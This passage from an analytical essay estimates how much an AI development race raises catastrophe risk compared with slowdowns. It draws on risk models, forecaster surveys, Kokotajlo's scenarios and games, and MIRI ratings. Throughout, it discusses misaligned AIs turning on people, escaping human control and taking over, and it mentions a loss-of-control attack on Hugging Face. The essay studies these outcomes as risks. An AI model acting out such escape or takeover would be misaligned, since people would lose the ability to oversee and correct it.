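A coordinated slowdown avoids the problem because the rival slows down too, which keeps its chance of winning at 10%. The total risk is 22%, even if the rival's AI gets no safer. Racing adds 9 percentage points of risk compared with a coordinated slowdown and 1 point compared with a unilateral one.

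Nobody has measured how much a slowdown would help a rival. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a country that is six months behind the leader and initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's discoveries. If the leader stops, the follower soon has little left to copy and needs 12 months to catch up. The risk is 80% if both race, 29% if the leader pauses alone for 12 months, and 27% if both pause for that long. A unilateral pause can therefore lower the risk nearly as much as a coordinated one while the lead lasts. Only a coordinated pause can safely go on longer, and at 24 months it lowers the risk to 7%. These figures assume that the first country to finish ends the danger from both. Without that assumption, the follower completes its own AI after the 24-month pause, and the risk is 79%.

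Slowing down at the wrong time can also increase the total risk. In Gan's model, a cap on monthly risk lowers the risk posed by the leader's own AI from 75% to 65%, but raises the total risk from 80% to 97%. The cap slows the leader mainly in the last stage, when AI is most dangerous, which gives the less careful follower time to catch up.

### Stored-up computing power

A pause could also let chips accumulate, so that AI development advances rapidly once the pause ends. Gan (2026) notes in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that the AI Futures Project and Bostrom both warn of this.

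Gan's model covers the period between AI that automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all mental work. Without a pause, this period lasts 18 months. In the model, computing power doubles every six months, and quadrupling it doubles the speed of research. If companies pause for the first 12 months, by the model's formulas they then need only about 11 more to finish, so the final system arrives about five months late instead of 12.

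Even so, an early pause during which nobody learns anything about safety lowers the risk in this model by about 5 percentage points, because companies then move through the later stages faster and spend less time with dangerous AI systems. But the model assumes that each advance carries the same risk at any speed. People who worry about stored-up computing power believe that a sudden jump is more dangerous than the same progress made gradually. If they are right, the pause could raise the risk. A pause without any safety learning also raises the risk in the model if it starts after about month 13, because the AI systems that companies keep using are already dangerous by then.

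The best reply is that a rule could limit what companies do with the extra chips. After a one-year pause, companies could match the original pace of research with an eighth of their computing power, instead of the half they would have needed a year earlier. They could use the rest to serve customers or do safety research. In one of Gan's examples, the risk falls from 75% to 15% when companies move their research chips to safety work for a year and then resume at the original pace.

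Extra computing power also makes an agreement harder to keep, because a country that cheats late in a pause has more chips to cheat with. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a follower that secretly advances needs 12 months to catch up if it starts when the pause begins, 8.6 months if it starts a year later and 5.7 months if it starts two years later. As the time to respond shrinks, countries need more intensive inspections. In Gan's main example, these cost more than the agreement is worth after about 19 months, or after nearly 32 months if the cost of inspections is halved.

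*AI 2040* proposes a much longer pause of five years, but its proposed joint control of the chip supply would help if that slowed the growth in computing power. Gan chose the payoffs and inspection costs for illustration, so the example shows why agreements may weaken with time but can't be used to predict when they would fail.

### When customers and governments want safety

Competition for customers could make AI safer if buyers can recognise a safer system and prefer it, and if the qualities they look for also prevent catastrophes.

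Chinese developers have recently begun paying more attention to safety. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and September 2026, only 3.6% of which came with a safety report from the developer. Tencent has since published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model that includes outside evaluations of severe risks. DeepSeek commissioned an outside assessment of whether its V4 Pro system could escape human control, and Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

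It is less clear that competition caused these changes. Thorbecke attributes them to debates abroad and growing pressure at home. Chinese officials have announced plans for AI legislation, and a government policy document published in September covers loss of control. A government could put the same pressure on a company with no rivals. Still, the changes weaken the argument against slowing down alone. If they lowered the rival's risk in the invented case from 40% to 30%, a unilateral slowdown would reduce the total risk by 5 percentage points instead of 1.

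Customers also notice only some faults. They can leave a company whose AI deletes their files, but they can't tell whether a well-behaved system would turn against people if it had the chance. Suppose a developer without rivals runs a 10% risk from faults that show up in ordinary use and a 10% risk from hidden ones. If competition halves the first risk and raises the second by half, the two effects cancel out. Competition would lower the total risk only if pressure from customers reduced it by more than rushing increased it.

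### Rivals as inspectors

Rivals have the skill, computing power and motive to find a company's mistakes, and a company without rivals may have nobody outside it who has all three. But each rival also builds its own AI, which could be dangerous too.

For example, suppose every developer's system has a 10% chance of a catastrophic fault, and its own tests catch 60% of such faults. A monopolist then leaves a 4% risk. Two developers that don't check each other leave a risk of about 8%. If each also catches 60% of the faults that the other misses, the risk falls to 3.2%. If their tests are similar and each catches only 30% of the faults that the other misses, the risk is 5.5%. Two developers are therefore safer than one only if each catches more than about half of what the other misses. With five developers, the other four would together have to catch more than about 80% of what each one misses.

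Rivals may be limited in how well they can scrutinize each other's AI systems, because they can't inspect unreleased ones and competition encourages secrecy. A monopolist could also give outside inspectors access that it would deny to a rival.

Scrutiny from rivals is a reason to prefer racing to a single project, but not to a coordinated slowdown, in which several developers could keep checking one another and would probably share more than they would while racing. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers can improve welfare in some environments, but a merger also reduces this scrutiny. If it slows the race, it would have to lower the risk by enough to make up for that loss.

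### Hurrying through a dangerous period

In their economics paper *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue more generally that faster technological progress can make humanity more likely to survive, even if it is more dangerous in the short run.

Speed affects "state risk", which comes from living with a technology, differently from "transition risk", which comes from developing a new one. Suppose people face a 1% risk each year until they invent a remedy. The total risk is 18% if that takes 20 years and 10% if it takes ten, so speed helps. Suppose instead that the danger comes from building ten new systems, each with a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is then 18% whether people build them over 20 years or ten.

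Their model also covers cases where speed changes the risk of each step. It makes the hazard rate proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power ζ (the Greek letter zeta). For a given amount of progress, and with safety policy held fixed,

cumulative hazard is proportional to speed^(ζ − 1)

At ζ = 0, all the risk is state risk, and doubling the speed halves the cumulative hazard. At ζ = 1, changing the speed does not affect the cumulative hazard. At ζ = 1.5, doubling the speed raises the risk from the ten systems from 18% to 25%.

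Trammell and Aschenbrenner add that as growth makes people richer, they become more willing to pay for safety. If governments respond well, the risk first rises and then falls, and faster growth brings the safer period sooner. Even then, the effect can be small. In one of their examples, a sudden ten-year leap in technology raises humanity's chance of survival from 65% by only about 0.7 percentage points. A commenter on the forum post *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* raises an objection that is especially relevant to an arms race: fear of being conquered can lead a society to spend on dangerous technology no matter how rich it is.

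Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude in a newer version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025) that the safest rate of technological growth is typically above zero and may easily be high. But they also write, in a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), that faster growth increases transition risk if the hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation.

Misalignment seems closer to transition risk. In slides for a January 2025 talk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner give "building an AI with unknown but immediate impact" as an example of transition risk. Haste probably also makes each step more dangerous (a ζ above 1), because it leaves less time to study one system before building the next.

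Some of the danger is still state risk, since a misaligned model already in use could cause a catastrophe in any month. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan assumes that each kind makes up half of the hazard. If safety research achieved nothing, limiting capability research to 7.7% of computing power would raise the risk by about 5 points, because people would live with dangerous models for longer. But under Gan's main assumption about how productive safety research is, an extra month at the start prevents about 50 times as much hazard as it adds. From about two months before the end of the 18-month period, an extra month adds more hazard than it prevents, because the current model is very dangerous by then and further research has little left to protect.

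Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main result also assumes that all the technologies that affect the risk speed up together. In one of their examples, safety measures improve with calendar time, however fast other technology advances. Speeding up the other technology can then make an otherwise avoidable catastrophe certain. An AI race has the same problem if alignment research can't keep pace with capability research.

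Faster AI progress might also shorten the time people are at risk from nuclear war or pandemics. That could be a good reason to hurry, but it wouldn't lower the racing penalty, which covers only misalignment catastrophes.

### Dangers of the slowdown itself

Under the slowdown in *AI 2040*, AI development is slower than in a race but still fast. A summary of the plan, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, describes a world in which only 8% of Americans do paid work by the mid-2030s. In the scenario, alignment becomes a science in 2038, people begin to trust AI systems in 2039, and they hand control to those systems in 2040.

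Critics of the scenario consider this handover too abrupt. A published date could also become a deadline, and even people without competitors, such as drug regulators, hurry to meet deadlines. If researchers had not solved alignment by 2040 and governments went ahead anyway, the slowdown would only have postponed the catastrophe.

Another criticism is that the plan takes rivalry between the United States and China too much for granted. Both governments might become cautious because they fear AI could weaken their power at home. Thorbecke similarly argues that Beijing has little reason to tolerate autonomous machines that threaten the Communist Party's control. If so, a plan based on mutual distrust could encourage the race it is meant to prevent. But if the distrust is justified, an agreement without inspections would favor whichever country cheated.

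Governments could avoid the deadline problem by ending the slowdown only when tests show that AI is safe enough. The slowdown might then have to last much longer, and growing computing power would give each country more opportunity to cheat.

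## Published estimates with and without a race

Many people have published a single probability of an AI catastrophe, but estimating how much racing adds to the risk requires two, one for a race and one for a slower path. Very few people have published both, and nobody appears to have done so for the same precisely defined event.

### Kokotajlo's two answers

Daniel Kokotajlo comes closest. In a July 2026 interview, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he put the chance of "total catastrophe" under *AI 2040*, his team's plan for a slowdown agreed with China, at something like 15%, and added that different people have different answers. He also said that AIs turning on people is "more likely than not under current conditions". If that means more than 50%, then

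racing penalty > 50% − 15% = 35 percentage points

and racing makes the risk more than 3.3 times as high.

However, the two answers describe different events. The 15% came up while Kokotajlo was discussing concentration of power, so "total catastrophe" probably includes dictatorship as well as misalignment. It may also include disasters during the wait, such as the nuclear war or engineered pandemic that Astral Codex Ten counts among the risks of a long delay. If so, the risk of a misalignment catastrophe under the plan is below 15%, and the gap is larger than the two figures suggest.

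The other answer could be too high for this purpose, because AIs might turn on people and lose. The attack on Hugging Face, described in the interview's headings as a "real-world loss of control", did little damage. Suppose that AIs have a 60% chance of turning on people during a race, that two-thirds of such attempts end in catastrophe, and that misalignment accounts for 10 of the 15 points under the plan. The penalty is then 30 points. If every attempt ended in catastrophe, it would be 50.

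The plan also changes much more than speed. Companies would publish how they train their models, and rivals could catch up. Countries would build new data centres in a way that let others destroy them if the deal collapsed. Kokotajlo expects the openness to speed up safety research and expose dangerous practices.

Kokotajlo's team has run about 100 role-playing exercises on the future of AI, and in about ten of them the players began with an informal US–China understanding to try something like the plan. Those games went much better on average. But in roughly two of them, the players limited computing power without making research transparent and learned little about alignment. A new administration then lifted the limits, and misaligned AIs took over. The games mostly reflect what the players and organisers already believe, so they are weak evidence about the real world, but they suggest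 that Kokotajlo would not expect a slower pace alone to bring the risk down to 15%.

Secrecy is one of the ways competition can cause harm. The racing penalty should therefore include the benefit of openness if racing is compared with a coordinated slowdown that ends secrecy, but not if companies would keep their secrets during the slowdown.

The 15% risk also applies only if governments adopt the plan. Its authors put the chance that they adopt it, or something like it, between 5% and 20%. Timewell (2026), a company column on the scenario, gives their range as 3% to 15%, with 25% to 50% for the path on which companies race as fast as they can. These are the chances that a path is taken, whereas the 15% risk is the chance that the plan ends badly once adopted. If a campaign for the plan had a 20% chance of succeeding, and failure left the risk at 50%, the campaign would lower the risk by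 7 percentage points rather than 35.

Kokotajlo gives no figure for smaller slowdowns. He thinks a few months would probably not be enough to solve alignment, and that human researchers working without AI help would probably need more than a decade. So on his view, racing presumably raises the risk by much less than 35 percentage points compared with an American slowdown that only used up the lead over China.

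### Other comparisons

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), rates the risk of losing control of AI in four futures. The team calls the risk low if countries jointly halt the most advanced AI work, high if governments continue to regulate lightly, and in between if countries hold each other back by threatening sabotage.

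The fourth future, an American national project that races to dominate AI, also gets a high rating, although a single project could impose safeguards centrally. So the team seems to think merging the American companies would do little good if the country kept racing.

Because the ratings are words, they don't give a numerical estimate of the penalty compared with a halt. If "low" meant anything from 5% to 20% and "high" anything from 50% to 95%, the penalty could be anywhere from 30 to 90 percentage points. MIRI also campaigns for a halt, the future that gets the low rating. That doesn't make the rating wrong, but someone who disagreed with MIRI about how hard alignment is would have little reason to accept it.

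People who estimate a high total risk don't always think racing adds much to it. One commenter on the AI Futures Project launch post for *AI 2040* puts the chance of extinction or loss of control at 98% if the leading companies continue roughly as they have. The commenter, who had only skimmed the plan, thinks regulating the research while letting it continue would barely lower the risk, and wants a ban on new models instead. This position is coherent, because someone who thinks alignment needs a completely different kind of research will see little value in doing the present kind more slowly.

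A 2021 survey of people working on long-term AI risk, discussed in the forum post *Predict responses to the "existential risk from AI" survey*, came closer to asking for a difference in risk. It first asked how likely the future is to be drastically worse because humanity did too little technical safety research, compared with an otherwise similar world in which 10,000 top researchers worked on the problem for the equivalent of 200 years before AGI. It then asked how likely the future is to be drastically worse because AI systems don't do what the people deploying them intended. The 44 respondents' answers averaged about 30% for the first question and about 40% for the second.

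If the first risk is entirely part of the second, about 10% would remain even after that enormous effort. The subtraction is crude, because some respondents gave a higher answer to the first question than to the second. It also measures the value of more research rather than the effect of racing. But one respondent, who answered 25% and 30%, connected the research to racing, arguing that a civilisation willing to make such an effort must also be willing to give up some competitiveness, and that this slack would remove most of the risk. Another, who answered 26% and 66%, explained the much wider gap partly by the possibility that safety always makes AI less capable and competition then leads to disaster.

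| Source | Event | Faster or default path | Slower or safer path | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, 2026 | AIs turn on people; "total catastrophe" | Over 50% | About 15% | Over 35 points | Over 3.3 |
| MIRI's governance team, 2025 | Loss of control | High | Low | Not given | Not given |
| Commenter on *AI 2040*, 2026 | Extinction or loss of control | 98% | Little lower | Small | Close to 1 |
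| 2021 survey, average | Drastically worse future | 40% | 10% (implied) | 30 points | 4 |
| 2021 survey, one respondent | Drastically worse future | 30% | 5% (implied) | 25 points | 6 |

Only Kokotajlo gives a number for something close to a race and another for something close to a coordinated slowdown. The table leaves out figures that researchers assumed to run a model, as Roussel and colleagues did.

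### What a total can and cannot show

Most published estimates give a total probability of catastrophe and don't separate out the effect of racing. In February 2026, organisers of a meeting on existential risk asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports a median of 25% and a mean of 34% among the 59 people who agreed to share their answers. The answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

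The question did not specify whether developers would be racing. One respondent wrote that competition between companies and countries means superintelligence will be built, and could not see how people would stay in control of it. That answer seems to assume a race, but someone else could give the same number while expecting a slowdown that fails.

A total does limit how large a person's racing penalty can be. Let q be the chance they give to a slowdown. Then

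total = q × risk with a slowdown + (1 − q) × risk with racing

The racing penalty can't exceed the risk with racing, which can't exceed total/(1 − q), where q is the chance of a slowdown. Someone who puts the total risk at 25% and the chance of a slowdown at 20% can therefore believe in a penalty of at most 31 percentage points. Their penalty could also be zero, or negative if they think a slowdown would be more dangerous than racing.

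The table applies this limit to several groups. The superforecasters are generalists with good records on shorter-term questions. Globaia's *Scenarios · takeoff · p(doom)* reports their estimate and the AI experts', both from a 2022 forecasting tournament. The "concerned" and "sceptical" groups are from *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, who brought together 22 people with opposing views.

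| Group | Event by 2100 | Total risk | Largest penalty if a slowdown has a 10% chance | If it has a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | Existential catastrophe from AI | 0.12% | 0.13 points | 0.24 points |
| Superforecasters | Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 0.42 points | 0.76 points |
| AI experts in the tournament | Extinction from AI | 3% | 3.3 points | 6 points |
| Concerned experts | Existential catastrophe from AI | 20% | 22 points | 40 points |
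| Safety leaders | Extinction or disempowerment | 25% | 28 points | 50 points |

Even if the sceptics thought that racing makes a catastrophe a hundred times as likely, it would add only a fraction of a percentage point to their estimate. For them, the case for a slowdown would have to rest mainly on other harms or on how much is at stake. According to a commenter on the survey of safety leaders, the 5th percentile of individual answers for extinction from AI in the 2022 tournament was about one in a million and the 95th was 37%, leaving out seven people who answered exactly zero.

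A low total doesn't always mean a low penalty, though. Someone who was 95% sure that governments would stop the race in time could have a total of 2% and still put the risk with racing at 40%. Unless forecasters state their q, readers can't tell this person from someone who thinks AI is harmless.

Personal estimates can also change quickly. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the risk of AI-caused extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. The new figure assumes no further progress on alignment. If racing raised the risk only by preventing such progress, it could account for at most 8 points of his estimate. Racing might still add a few points through careless deployment, and the estimate doesn't cover loss of control without extinction. His revision of at least 32 points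 is about as large as the gap in Kokotajlo's answers.

### Arriving later is different from racing less

Among the safety leaders, people who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risk estimates (correlation −0.25). Half of them expected a 50% chance of AGI by a date between 2031 and 2036, and the standard deviation of the risk estimates was 24 points. If the dates follow a bell curve, each additional year before AGI corresponds to a risk estimate about 1.6 points lower, or 16 points over a decade.

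The correlation compares different people, and those who expect AGI soon may also think alignment is harder, so it doesn't measure the effect of a ten-year slowdown. With 59 respondents, it also narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

*Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, a research note, compares three worlds in which AI research is fully automated in 2027, 2035 or 2045. It argues that an AI takeover is probably less likely in the later worlds because safety researchers would have had more time. AI would also probably improve more gradually once automation began, which would let people use weaker, trusted systems to watch stronger ones. The main counterargument is that today's models may be unusually easy to align because they learn from human writing, whereas a later system could rest on a more dangerous technique.

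The note has no figures for takeover, but its two contributors estimate the chance of avoiding an extreme concentration of power if there is no takeover. One gives 76% for 2027, 80% for 2035 and 75% for 2045. The other gives 80%, 87% and 80%. Both think 2035 is best, largely because they expect China to be more influential by 2045.

These worlds differ in when automation arrives, and developers could race in all of them. If the technology is difficult, automation could arrive in 2045 even after twenty years of racing. China might have caught up by then, which would make the race closer. A forecast conditional on the arrival date therefore can't replace one conditional on what developers do.

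### Forecasts that depend on an agreement

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a method in which experts build simple networks of forecasting questions about AI risk, where the answer to one question changes the probabilities of others. The method could be adapted to compare the risk with and without a race. One question could be whether the United States and China will have a verified agreement to slow AI by 2030, and forecasters would give the risk of catastrophe for each answer.

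For example, suppose a forecaster gives the agreement a 10% chance and puts the risk at 15% with it and 50% without it. The overall risk estimate is then 46.5%. News of an agreement would lower it by 31.5 percentage points, while news that there would be none would raise it by only 3.5, because the forecaster already expected that. The agreement question is useful because a "yes", though unlikely, would change the estimate so much.

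But a forecast of this kind mixes the effect of an agreement with what the agreement reveals about the world. Governments that can negotiate a slowdown are probably also better at regulating AI in other ways. Suppose that competent and incompetent governments are equally likely, and that a slowdown always lowers the risk by 10 points:

| Governments | Chance of a slowdown | Risk with racing | Risk with a slowdown |
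|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| Incompetent | 5% | 60% | 50% |

Most slowdowns happen in the competent world, so a forecaster who knew all these numbers would correctly put the risk at 23% if there is a slowdown and 48% if there is a race. The slowdown itself accounts for only 10 points of that 25-point gap.

The bias can also go the other way. If governments agree to slow down only after frightening accidents, slowdowns will be most common where AI is most dangerous, and the gap will look too small. The question should hold the rest of the world fixed to avoid both problems. Forecasters could imagine the same companies, governments and technology in 2028, then estimate the risk if an agreement to slow down narrowly passes and the risk if it narrowly fails.

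The same doubt applies to Kokotajlo's 15%. In *AI 2040*, the American government makes only good decisions, and he thinks alignment can probably be solved "if we do Plan A really well". A government that good might have lowered the risk somewhat even without an agreement.

### Who answers, and what they have in mind

Surveys of people who work on existential risk attract people who think the risk is high. One commenter on the survey of safety leaders guesses that the invitees represent about 30% of the thinking in the field. Another lists groups that don't fit the meeting's dominant outlook well, including MIRI researchers, pause campaigners, academics and people around Anthropic. This commenter describes the Anthropic group as more positive about racing. An average racing penalty from such a meeting would therefore depend on how many people came from each group.

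In the 2021 survey, MIRI employees made up 5 of the 27 respondents who named an employer. According to a comment under the prediction post, the average for "non-MIRI-identified" respondents was about 18.7% and the median was 10%, compared with overall averages of 30% and 40%. The whole difference can't be attributed to MIRI employees, because another 17 respondents did not give an affiliation.

Estimates may also differ because people have different events in mind. One of the safety leaders put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. Another would not count it as disempowerment if human preferences continued to have a major influence on the future. In a passage quoted under the same survey, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt guesses that an AI takeover would lead to extinction about 25% of the time. At that rate, a 20% chance of takeover implies a 5% chance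 of extinction, and racing would add a quarter as much to the probability of extinction as to the probability of takeover. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a less extreme outcome than existential catastrophe, the sceptics' median rose from 0.12% to 1% and the concerned group's from 20% to 32%.

Some estimates don't specify a period, so a slowdown that only postponed a catastrophe would not change them. Globaia notes that the 10% figure from AI Impacts' December 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers has no date attached. Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* warns against comparing estimates directly because their conditions, periods and definitions of "doom" differ. It also marks which people on its list build or fund AI systems, since they may have a stake in the answer.

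Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number just seen or given, could distort both the totals and the differences. Some of the safety leaders read the meeting's memos before answering. An organiser replied that many had probably answered before reading them, and had thought about the questions long before. A question about racing would add another anchor. Someone who has just put the risk with racing at 40% may adjust that figure only slightly for a slowdown, or may lower it a lot because they take the second question as a hint that the answers should differ.

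One solution is to ask half the respondents about a race and the other half about a slowdown, so that nobody sees both questions. But opinions vary so much that this requires many respondents. With 59 respondents and the spread found among the safety leaders, the estimated penalty would have a margin of error of about 12 points. Researchers would need about 180 respondents to have an 80% chance of detecting a true penalty of 10 points.

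A more informative survey would ask respondents for the chance of solving alignment with three months, one year, three years and ten years of lead time, all else equal. The answers would give each respondent's estimate of the curve F(t). Researchers could then calculate the penalty for racing compared with a slowdown of any length, and see whether people disagree about the value of time or only about the total risk. No such survey appears to have been published.
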